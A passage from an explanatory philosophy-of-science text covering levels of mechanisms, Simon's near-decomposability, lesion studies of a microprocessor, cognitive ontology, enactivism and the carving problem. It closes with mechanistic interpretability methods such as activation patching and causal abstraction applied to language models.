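Mechanists reply, in part, that the exclusion argument is about how two properties of the whole brain relate, not how a whole relates to one of its parts. Two toothpicks, one resting across the other, can catapult a raisin, although neither can alone. Kim himself thought it obvious that wholes have powers their parts lack, and gave the example of a table that weighs ten kilograms although none of its parts does. So even if the exclusion argument succeeded, a hippocampus could still do things that its individual neurons can't.

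The memory itself needs another defence, which Povich and Craver base on what a cause is. When a neuron fires and releases neurotransmitter, a particular arrangement of ions and channels makes up the impulse, and Kim would count that arrangement as the sufficient cause of the release. But if a few ions had been elsewhere and the voltage had risen just as much, the neuron would still have released the neurotransmitter. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, as James Woodward holds, the impulse is the cause and most details of the arrangement are not. By the same reasoning, the mouse's memory causes the turn if the mouse would have turned left in any of the states that realise the memory, but not without the memory.

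This reply is a good guide to which facts a scientist should cite, but it may not answer Kim, who thought that a cause *produces* its effect. The ions are doing something when the voltage rises, whether or not a slightly different arrangement would have had the same effect. The reply works only for someone who already accepts the difference-making view, on which something can be sufficient for an effect without being its cause.

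A mechanist could instead deny that the memory and the physical state are distinct. Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have argued that a mental state seems to have many realisers mainly because philosophers describe the mental state coarsely and the brain in fine detail. But even if both are described in equal detail, it is awkward to call them identical. Suppose chess players lose a rook mid-game and replace it with a biscuit. They still have the same rook in play but a different object, so it is hard to say that the rook *is* the object. Povich and Craver therefore prefer to say that the organised parts "exhaustively constitute" the whole's activity, and they admit that the theory of mechanisms doesn't settle the metaphysics by itself. *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation* tries to settle it with an account on which no level is more fundamental than another. If that is right,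 Kim needs a further reason to think that the physical state excludes the memory and not the reverse.

### Whether there are levels at all

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that levels of mechanisms are either incoherent or just composition under another name. Eronen uses the retina to show the problem with defining when two things are at the same level. Rods and cones are both components of the mechanism that turns light into neural signals, and neither is a component of the other, so they are at the same level by an earlier criterion of Craver's. But a sodium channel inside a rod is also a component of that mechanism, and neither the channel nor a cone is a component of the other. The cone is therefore at the same level as both the rod and the rod's channel. If being at the same level is transitive, the rod is at the same level as its own channel, even though the channel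 is one of its parts.

One could avoid this by counting only *direct* components, those that aren't also components of some other component. But then a sodium channel in a rod and an identical channel in a cone are never at the same level, since each is a direct component of a different cell. Spatial memory would have a branching tree of components instead of one level of molecules and one of synapses, and NMDA receptors in different kinds of neuron would not share a level.

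Eronen also doubts that scientists need the notion of levels. In ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of about 16,500 articles, or under 3.5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because neuroscientists can explain an animal's behaviour by its parts without using the phrase. Eronen's proposal to replace levels with the clearer concepts of composition and scale is more persuasive. A rod can affect another cell and can also release glutamate, which is much smaller. Glutamate isn't a component of that other cell, so the two effects differ in the size of the things affected, not in composition. Scale is continuous and applies everywhere, so using it doesn't require dividing things into layers.

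Craver responds by giving up the criterion for being at the same level. The four levels of spatial memory follow a single branch of the tree, and nothing follows about receptors on other branches. Eronen objects that a scheme in which things can be at different levels but never at the same one is hardly a scheme of levels. He and Craver then have very little left to disagree about except the word "level". Both accept that mechanisms contain components that contain further components, and both reject layers that extend across nature. But Eronen's argument does require a correction to Craver and Bechtel's claim that causation happens only *within* levels, which is no longer informative if sameness of level means nothing. They should say instead that a thing and its own component don't cause changes in each other, which still supports their treatment of Hal's tennis.

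Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, mainly criticise the idea of universal layers, which is common in ecology textbooks. This idea requires things at one level always to consist of things at the next level down. The biologist Burton Guttman had already pointed out exceptions. Tissues consist of cells together with large molecules that hold the cells in place, ecosystems include molecules of food waste as well as populations, and single-celled organisms don't consist of cells. Potochnik and McGill would use scale instead, and speak of "quasi levels" where causal processes turn out to cluster at some scale. Povich and Craver can accept all these examples because they never required different mechanisms to have the same kinds of parts, and they point out that the levels in a star do not match those in a starfish.

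Baxendale lists James DiFrisco and Eronen among those who have asked whether the concept of levels has outlived its usefulness. DiFrisco proposes defining levels by time scales, or how fast processes run. The idea has a history in ecology and makes good sense of some cases. Sodium channels open and close within milliseconds, so over the several seconds of a mouse's swim, their combined effect matters more than the timing of each channel. Changes that take weeks, such as growth, are slow enough to ignore during the swim.

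Time scales also allow comparisons that levels of mechanisms don't, because the rates of any two processes can be compared, even in different animals. But ordering processes by time scale can conflict with ordering them by composition. Lasting LTP requires neurons to make new proteins, which takes much longer than a swim to the platform. A ranking by speed therefore places protein synthesis above the swim, even though it happens inside cells. DiFrisco could accept that ranking, but it doesn't show which processes make up the swim. Constitutive explanation still requires composition, with time scale as additional information.

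The dispute about the word "level" continues. At a 2022 conference, the talk *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* explored dropping it in all but the most specific uses, such as the levels of a building. Another talk at the conference, *Defending Levels*, called such eliminativism an over-reaction and recommended stating which sense is meant. Stating the sense is the simpler remedy, since most of the errors described above come from mixing senses, and readers can check a sense that has been stated.

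### Marr's levels and language models

Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to large language models. They suggest that computer scientists, who have built systems they don't understand, can borrow methods from those who have long studied the human mind, and they sort the methods by level:

| Marr's level | Question about the model | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does it solve, and what would the ideal solution be? | Predicting behaviour from the training objective; comparing behaviour with ideal standards, such as the rules of probability |
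| Algorithmic | What representations and processes does it use? | Analysing systematic errors, judgements of similarity and hidden associations |
| Implementation | How do its units and connections carry these out? | Recording internal activity and intervening on it |

The computational level is a natural place to start, because people choose a language model's training objective and so know exactly what it is. Language models first learn to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues inferred that the models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so these figures don't show how often current models make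 such mistakes, but they do show that someone can predict a particular error without knowing anything about a model's internal workings.

Researchers can also compare a model with an ideal. For any two events A and B, coherent judgements of probability satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If a model gives these four probabilities as 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the result is −0.1 rather than zero, so its judgements are incoherent. GPT-4's results differed from zero systematically, in a pattern similar to people's.

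At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychologists who had only behavioural evidence. People judge two musical notes less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem more alike again. These judgements can be represented as distances between points on a spiral, and the judgements of a language model trained on text fit a spiral too. Other tests look for associations that a model doesn't express when asked directly. GPT-4 advised against stereotypes when asked whether women are poor at management, but when asked to pair names with words, it often matched "Julia" with "home" and "Ben" with "salary".

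These results are harder to interpret than the training objective. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, as Townsend showed for memory search, so a spiral in a model's judgements is evidence about how it represents pitch but doesn't establish which steps it goes through. Ku and colleagues also infer from the errors of image-processing models that these models handle several objects in parallel. Such models easily spot an object with a unique feature, but when they must find one by a combination of features, they do worse as more objects appear. The inference is reasonable, though psychologists have struggled to confirm similar inferences about people.

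The implementation level offers more direct tests, because researchers can change a network's internal activity and see how this affects its behaviour. Ku and colleagues compare this with using light to control neurons in an animal's brain.

The units of a network are less obviously an implementation in Marr's sense. They are numbers that a computer chip stores and combines, and another chip could run the same network, much as transistors or toothed wheels can carry out the same method of adding. One could therefore regard the units and connections as a very detailed algorithm and the chip as the hardware. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Marr's scheme also does not divide a network into parts. A group of units that work together and a single unit within it both fall under "implementation", although the unit may be a component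 of the group.

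## Decomposition: dividing a cognitive system into parts

To find a mechanism's components, researchers have to divide a system into parts, and they can't assume that it will divide neatly. Herbert Simon gave an influential reason to expect that it usually will. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that complex systems are often hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers.

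### Simon's watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When a customer calls, Hora loses only the small assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus goes out of business.

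Suppose that the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing while a watchmaker adds any one part. The chance that Tempus finishes a watch without a call is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043

or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but his chance of finishing any one of them without a call is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computing course, shows that this is too high by a factor of two. To add the last of *k* parts, a watchmaker needs 1/0.99 attempts on average, and before each attempt the other *k* − 1 parts have to be in place. If S(k) is the average number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts, then

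S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / 0.99

Since S(0) = 0, this works out as

S(k) = 100 × (1/0.99^k − 1)

Assembling ten parts takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora needs about 1,174 steps for his 111 assemblies. Tempus needs 2,316,257, nearly 2,000 times as many. Simon had mistakenly counted the work lost per interruption instead of per completed assembly.

Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms to build on, so most complex systems in nature should be hierarchies. But the story is only about assembly. The two finished watches are equally complex, and Hora's subassemblies might affect one another very strongly once the watch is running. Whether someone can understand a running system piece by piece depends on a further property, *near-decomposability*. A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact more strongly with one another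 than with components of other parts.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles do not. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two equal cubicles. The cubicles start at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and at 20 and 30 in the other. A few hours later, both cubicles in the colder room will be close to 15 degrees and both in the warmer room close to 25. After several days, the whole building will be at 20. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost as if the other weren't there. Over several days, the rooms affect each other, but only their average temperatures matter, so one thermometer per room is enough.

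This makes a nearly decomposable system easy to study, because an investigator can work on one part at a time. Simon admitted that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have the property but thought it was common in nature. Saltzer is more cautious and thinks that meteorologists, for example, model the weather as a hierarchy only because it makes the model tractable. Psychologists could be modelling the mind as a hierarchy for the same reason. Simon also observed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. If the brain has subsystems, they therefore need not be compact regions.

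### Dividing a capacity and dividing a brain

In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described *decomposition* and *localisation* as heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can mislead. Researchers can decompose a capacity into simpler operations, as Sternberg did with the recognition of a digit. They can also decompose the physical system into parts, as anatomists do when they distinguish the hippocampus from the visual cortex. Localisation means assigning each operation to the part that carries it out.

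Neither kind of decomposition determines the other. Several parts might compare digits together, and one part might both compare digits and do something else. A researcher may therefore have a good list of operations without being able to find them in the brain, or a perfect map of the brain without knowing what any region does.

Localisation can also go wrong when researchers stop decomposing a system too early. In 1897, the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he attributed the whole capacity to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists later discovered that fermentation involves about a dozen enzymes, most of them responsible for a different step. Further decomposition corrected Buchner's mistake, but it may not help if each part's activity depends so heavily on the others that no operation belongs to one part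 alone.

When the heuristics fail, it is often hard to know why. The system may have no separable parts, or the researchers may have looked for the wrong operations. Researchers can test what the methods can do on a system whose parts and operations are already known.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. An almost identical chip ran the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the circuits under a microscope, worked out how 3,510 of the chip's transistors are connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. (A transistor is a tiny electronic switch.)

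Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other modules, such as registers, which store numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this organisation.

Jonas and Kording studied three "behaviours" of the chip, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Nobody played them. The simulation simply started each game, and the test was whether the chip managed to draw the first frame. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by fixing each in the "on" position:

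| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) A neuroscientist who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 186 are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any game can use. Suppose that only *Donkey Kong* subtracts two numbers before it draws its first frame. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, even though the circuit isn't specific to *Donkey Kong* and a fourth game might need it too. Similarly, some of the 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference may be essential after the first frame.

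The lesions did show that each of the 186 transistors is necessary for one game to start. This is good evidence that the transistors belong to the mechanism for starting that game, but it reveals little about what they do. A researcher could show that they meet every test of constitutive relevance and still not know that the chip contains an adder.

Other methods had similar results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular features of a picture. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which has a direct role in setting the brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which infers that one signal influences another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic,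 but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Both are real, but identifying them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

*Donkey Kong* may simply have been a bad choice of phenomenon. Jonas and Kording themselves grant that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. To see why, suppose that the chip only adds, and that a lesion stops it carrying from the last binary column to the next. It will still add 1 and 2 correctly, because

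01 + 10 = 11

requires no carrying. But it will give 00 instead of 10 for 1 + 1. From a few such errors, an experimenter could work out what the damaged part does, whereas a blank screen gives almost no clue.

This reply is correct, but it assumes that the experimenter already knows that addition is one of the chip's operations. Jonas and Kording could have looked for adders because engineers had told them that processors have them. Nobody can give neuroscientists a list of the brain's operations, and it is extremely hard to devise a task that requires only one of them. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study to raise the question of whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour. The carrying example suggests that researchers need a good analysis of the behaviour before they can interpret damage to the parts.

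Unlike a microprocessor, a brain can compensate for damage, and a large mammalian brain has far more specialised parts than this chip. Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from one to the other, but they see little reason to expect their methods to be more meaningful when applied to brains.

### Regions with many uses

Most of the transistors that were necessary for at least one game were necessary for all three. Brain regions also seem to contribute to many tasks. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in speech, but it also becomes active in some tasks that involve no speech, such as recognising other people's actions. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson explains such findings by *neural reuse*. On this theory, circuits that originally served one purpose acquire others during evolution or individual development, often without losing the original one.

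Brain imaging provides limited evidence because a region can be active in a task without contributing to it, and because each region in a typical scan contains so many neurons that different ones may be responsible for different tasks. Even if the same neurons serve many tasks, the brain could still be decomposed into parts. An adder, for example, performs the same operation in every game that uses it. Reuse is evidence against assigning whole capacities, such as language, to single regions, but those regions could still perform simpler operations that many capacities share.

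In *Motivations for the Kohler strategy*, Anderson accepts that explanation by components suits a brain that is decomposable or nearly so, but regards the real brain as a massive network in which several changing hierarchies cut across one another. If so, a region may belong to several subsystems at once, and its operation may depend on which of them is active. For instance, neurons in area MT respond to the direction of motion, but also to depth. One could describe both responses as a single, more abstract operation, such as "analysing the layout of a moving scene". But a more abstract description explains less about any particular task, and the claim that each region has one operation is interesting only if the operation is described specifically enough for the claim to be wrong.

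Neural reuse also raises doubts about psychologists' categories, such as "perception", "emotion", "memory" and "attention". A *cognitive ontology* is a list of mental capacities and how they relate to one another. In the standard framework of cognitive neuroscience, these categories are real kinds that explain behaviour and exist in neural activity. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, asks whether they correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain, or whether scientists should revise or even abandon them.

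### Tasks, capacities and mechanisms

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that using the brain to settle the list of cognitive capacities is circular, because it requires solutions to three problems that depend on one another. On this approach, two tasks count as tests of the same capacity if they engage the same mechanism.

The *operationalisation problem* is to justify the claim that a task measures a particular capacity. For example, psychologists use the stop-signal task to study response inhibition, the capacity to hold back an action one is about to perform. Participants must press a key when they see a face, unless a stop signal follows. Suppose someone normally presses the key after 500 milliseconds, and stops half the time when the signal comes 200 milliseconds after the face. Stopping must then take about 300 milliseconds,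 since it finishes before the key press about as often as after it. Psychologists treat this estimate as a measure of how well a person can inhibit responses.

Psychologists also use the Simon task (named after a different Simon) to study response inhibition. In this task, a person might have to press a button on the left when something appears on the right. People do this more slowly than when the sides match, perhaps because they have to suppress a tendency to respond on the right. But one could also describe the task as a test of decision-making or of choosing between responses. Nobody can observe response inhibition independently of such tasks to check whether both measure it. Agreement between the results of the two tasks would support the claim that they both measure response inhibition only if we had already decided that they measure the same thing.

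Evidence from the brain can help researchers decide how to divide a cognitive system. Francken and colleagues cite a finding by McDermott and others that remembering a list of words and remembering a childhood experience activate partly different regions. This suggests that "remembering" covers more than one capacity. But the inference requires a way to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, which is the *abstraction problem*. No two brains are exactly alike, so some differences have to be irrelevant. For example, researchers have given versions of the stop-signal task to people, monkeys, rats and sheep. If every difference in the wiring counts, not even two people stop in the same way, but if hardly any count, a sheep may share a mechanism with a lift that has a "cancel" button.

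The *boundary problem* is how to distinguish a mechanism from its background conditions. Theories of constitutive relevance try to solve it. For example, in the stop-signal task, the mechanism for response inhibition includes the processes that detect the signal if the capacity is "stopping when told to", but not if it is "cancelling an action once one has decided to". To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the capacity is and how the task elicits it, which was the original question.

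Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is fatal. The scientists who first measured temperature faced a similar problem. They couldn't check a thermometer without some other way of knowing the temperature, yet they improved their instruments and their concept of temperature together. The comparison shows that such a circle can be escaped gradually, but not that cognitive neuroscience will manage it. Thermometers of different designs eventually agreed closely, and psychologists would need similar agreement among their tasks. The argument is stronger against rebuilding the list of capacities from brain data alone, since the data can't be sorted into mechanisms without some prior idea of what the mechanisms are for.

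### Systems that may not divide

Some philosophers believe that many biological systems have no right division into parts. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that mechanistic explanation is defined by decomposition and localisation, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. Silberstein's dilemma about localised parts is based on this argument. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes these violations to context and to constraints on the whole system, and argues that they don't result merely from describing the brain as a network.

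How quickly a signal can cross a network depends on the pattern of links and isn't a property of any single node. In a ring of twenty nodes, each connected only to its two neighbours, a signal needs ten steps to reach the opposite side. Adding a single link straight across reduces this to one step between the nodes it joins and shortens many other routes. Mechanists can easily account for this, because they have always said that a mechanism needs organisation as well as parts, and the nodes and links can still be identified.

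A harder case arises when the parts continuously influence one another. Let *x* and *y* be the activity of two groups of neurons, each of which fades on its own but excites the other with strength *c*, a number between 0 and 1:

dx/dt = −x + cy

dy/dt = −y + cx

If both groups start with the same activity, the activity of each after a time *t* is its starting value multiplied by

e^(−(1 − c)t)

When *c* is 0.01, the system is nearly decomposable. Each group loses almost all its activity within ten units of time, just as it would in isolation. When *c* is 0.99, each group still has 90 per cent of its activity after ten units. The pair could then store a memory that neither group could hold alone for more than a moment, so someone who studied each group in isolation would find nothing that looked like memory.

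Enactivists think that much of cognition is like this. *Enactivism*, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1990s, holds that cognition arises from the continuous interaction between a living organism and its environment. Enactivists also emphasise that the processes in a living thing depend on one another to exist. A cell's membrane keeps the molecules of its metabolism together, and the metabolism repairs the membrane. Neither process would last long without the other, whereas a watch wheel survives being removed from the watch. Some enactivists also argue that two people in conversation form a single system, because they adjust their speech and movements to each other, and that this interaction explains some social understanding better than anything inside either person's head.

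Mechanists can accept all these examples. The minimal definition allows loops, scattered or short-lived parts, and mechanisms that extend beyond one skull. A membrane is a part of the cell with its own activity, even if it would soon fall apart without the rest. In the model of two groups, *x* and *y* stand for the activity of real parts and *c* for a real connection between them. An experimenter who weakened the connection could predict how much sooner the memory would fade. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements offers less, since its variable describes only the movement to be explained.

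The model therefore shows that a system can have a mechanism without being nearly decomposable. One can decompose the model into two groups of neurons, but can't localise the memory in either group. Silberstein and Chemero could reply that mechanists have escaped the dilemma only by loosening their account. That seems true of mechanists who defined mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localisation, but not of those who began with the minimal definition.

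This reply has a drawback, however. Simon's building was easy to understand because an investigator could study one room at a time. In a strongly coupled system, knowledge of the separate parts is a poor guide to the whole, and with thousands of parts instead of two, a researcher may have to simulate everything at once. Enactivists are right that studying parts in isolation can then be a bad strategy. But to refute the mechanists, they would need a system in which no part keeps a stable enough identity for an equation or diagram to represent it. Neither strong interaction nor mutual dependence shows that the brain is such a system.

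### Which parts are the right ones

Even when a system can be divided into parts, there is usually more than one way to divide it. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principle for choosing among these ways, and illustrates this *carving problem* with a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when it is exposed to neurotransmitter. The textbook explanation refers to the membrane, its channels and the ions that pass through them. One could instead cut the neuron into four large chunks from one end to the other. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. This account is true and causal, and it describes organised parts, but no biologist would accept the "quarter-neurons" as the neuron's working parts.

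Craver lists several conditions that real components should meet, and Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet them all. Scientists should be able to detect a component with different kinds of instrument, and ordinary instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron. An electron microscope, for example, records only how dense the material is at each point, and the scientist divides it into parts. Scientists should also be able to change other things by manipulating the component, and it should exist under normal conditions. A quarter-neuron meets both of these conditions. Finally, a component should have a stable cluster of properties. A quarter-neuron changes in countless small ways, but its tendency to pass on the signal, which is the property that matters here, can be as stable as the behaviour of the whole neuron. Requiring the *most* stable properties would be no better,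 because it would favour the particles of basic physics over channels and membranes.

Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude quarter-neurons either. Changing one quarter can change whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes each quarter. Machamer and colleagues suggest that the right components are those that scientists in a field accept as unproblematic. Franklin-Hall compares this with defining a species as any group that taxonomists call a species, which may pick out the right groups but doesn't explain why they are right.

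Mechanists often say that the phenomenon determines the parts. The phenomenon does rule out irrelevant parts, such as the neuron's equipment for repairing DNA, but it can't fully determine the relevant ones, because it is the same in both accounts of the neuron and gives no reason to prefer either.

One could make the phenomenon more detailed by also asking why the neuron stops signalling when a toxin blocks its sodium channels. The textbook account explains this, while on the other account we can say only that some chunks no longer respond. But then we favour the channels because we want to explain a wider range of phenomena and prefer parts that help explain many of them. That preference is sensible, and mechanists could adopt it as a principle, but it goes beyond the claim that a single phenomenon determines how to divide the system into parts.

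Near-decomposability is a better reason to reject quarter-neurons. The material on either side of a cut interacts as strongly across the cut as with its other neighbours, so one could move the cut slightly along the cell and the account would work just as well. One can't move the edge of a channel this way, because strong chemical bonds hold the protein together and only weaker forces connect it to its surroundings.

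This still leaves open how weak an interaction has to be to mark a boundary. Simon noted that a threshold just below the strength of the bonds within molecules divides matter into molecules. A higher threshold would divide it into atoms. Neither the strengths of the interactions nor the phenomenon being explained determines the parts alone, but together they can, because the phenomenon has a time scale. Explaining what happens in Simon's building over a few hours requires treating the cubicles as parts, but the rooms are enough for explaining what happens over several days.

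They don't settle every case. In the model of two groups of neurons, adding and subtracting the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = −(1 − c)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(1 + c)(x − y)

The sum and the difference of the two activities now change independently of each other. If weak interaction is the test, they are perfect parts, and the memory can even be assigned to the sum. But neither is a physical structure that an anatomist could find or a surgeon could remove. Anyone who thinks the two groups are the real parts needs a further reason, such as that experimenters can act on each group separately. People who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice, because a feature they find may split into several when they repeat the analysis more finely.

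## Finding mechanisms inside trained neural networks

Researchers can record and change any number inside an artificial neural network, but they have to find out which numbers work together and what they do. Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds to the numbers in them. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then uses the weights to average the information from them. A small network of simple units then processes each position separately. The numbers these parts produce from a particular text are called *activations*. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 12 layers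 with 12 heads each. Llama-3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total.

### Why interpretability researchers look for mechanisms

Engineers choose how many layers and attention heads a network has, but training determines what the heads do. *Mechanistic interpretability* research explains a trained network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and their causal roles. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should borrow their strategies from the life sciences, because the best way to study a sufficiently complex network is to treat it like an organism.

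Many tools for explaining AI decisions have a narrower aim than finding mechanisms. LIME, for example, shows which features of an input mattered most to a particular decision, but not how the network reached it or what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook illustrate the difference with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

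Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons, called curve detectors, respond to curves. Olah and colleagues generated the images that activated each neuron most strongly, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and traced the connections back from the curve detectors. They found that neurons for small striped patterns feed into neurons for lines, and that neurons for lines and rough curves feed into the curve detectors. About 50,000 connection weights carry out this fairly simple procedure.

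To check whether the neurons were instead responding to a few familiar curved objects, Olah and colleagues tested them with artificial curves and found that changing the colour or filling made no difference. One of the team then used their account to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Kästner and Crook call this step recomposition, and its success is good evidence that the account leaves out nothing essential. The earlier steps, decomposition and localisation, are the same heuristics that Bechtel and Richardson described in biology.

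In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree that the field is looking for mechanisms in the new mechanists' sense, but they object to the common contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioural" research on AI. Researchers have to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism, and a network's pattern of errors can help them test a proposed mechanism, as response times did in research on memory search.

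### Ablation and patching

An *ablation* disables a component, for example by replacing its output with zero. If the network then fails at a task, this is evidence that the task depends on the component. But knowing that a part is necessary reveals little about what it does, a weakness shared by Jonas and Kording's similar experiments on the transistors of a microprocessor. Ablation can also mislead. If a head's output normally varies between 5 and 6, a zero may disrupt the later layers because it is an unusual value, not because they lack the information that the head usually supplies.

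*Activation patching* avoids much of this problem. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and stores the activations from the second, then reruns the first input, replacing one component's activation with the stored one and letting the network compute the rest. If the output changes as expected from the second input, the component carries information that differs between the two inputs, and the rest of the network uses it.

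Patching overrides a component's usual causes, as an ideal intervention must. Because it inserts an activation stored from a normal run, it also comes closer than ablation to meeting the matching condition in Craver, Glennan and Povich's criterion, which requires experimenters to produce the same kind of activity that occurs naturally.

### Causal abstraction

Patching one component tests one claim about it, while *causal abstraction* is a standard for a whole explanation. It holds when interventions on a simple model and on a detailed one yield matching results. Here the simple model is the algorithm that researchers think the network follows, and the detailed model is the network itself. Researchers also need a *mapping* that specifies which activations stand for each of the algorithm's variables.

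Suppose that a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that we think it does so in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

We choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). With the base input, S is 3 and the output is 6. With the source input, S is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace S with its value from the source, the output is

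9 + 3 = 12

We then do the same to the network. We run it on the source input, record the activations of the neurons that we think store S, and copy them into a run on the base input. If we are right, the network will output 12. The output would still be 6 if these neurons had no effect, and 15 if they already held the final answer.

One pair of inputs is not enough to show that the neurons store *a* + *b*, because the output would also be 1 + 11 = 12 if they stored *b* + *c*. A source input of (4, 5, 10) separates the two hypotheses, because copying *a* + *b* gives 9 + 3 = 12 and copying *b* + *c* gives 1 + 15 = 16. Researchers therefore test many pairs and measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A perfect score is 1.

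Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this idea as a common theory for many methods in the field, including patching. The idea is also close to a testable version of Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, with the algorithm as the model and the network as the mechanism. With large language models, researchers usually have to accept a looser match between the two, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their goal as approximate causal abstraction.

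### How a language model follows an abstract rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how language models complete a simple pattern. Each text contained two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The rule here is ABA, so the missing token is "ks". In other texts the rule was ABB, so the last two tokens of each example were the same. Yang and colleagues chose the tokens at random, so a model couldn't find the answer from associations between particular tokens. Psychologists have used tasks like this to argue that people process symbols. Llama-3.1 70B gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

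Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* identify the role of the last token in each example. At the second "iac", they give most weight to the first "iac" but pass on its position instead of its identity. The result amounts to "same as the first token", or role A, whatever the token is.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the next role. At the end of the text, they take the roles from the two complete examples and predict another A.
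- In later layers, *retrieval heads* turn the role back into a token. They use the predicted A to pick out the first token of the unfinished example, "ks".

To test the first two stages, they patched activations between texts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

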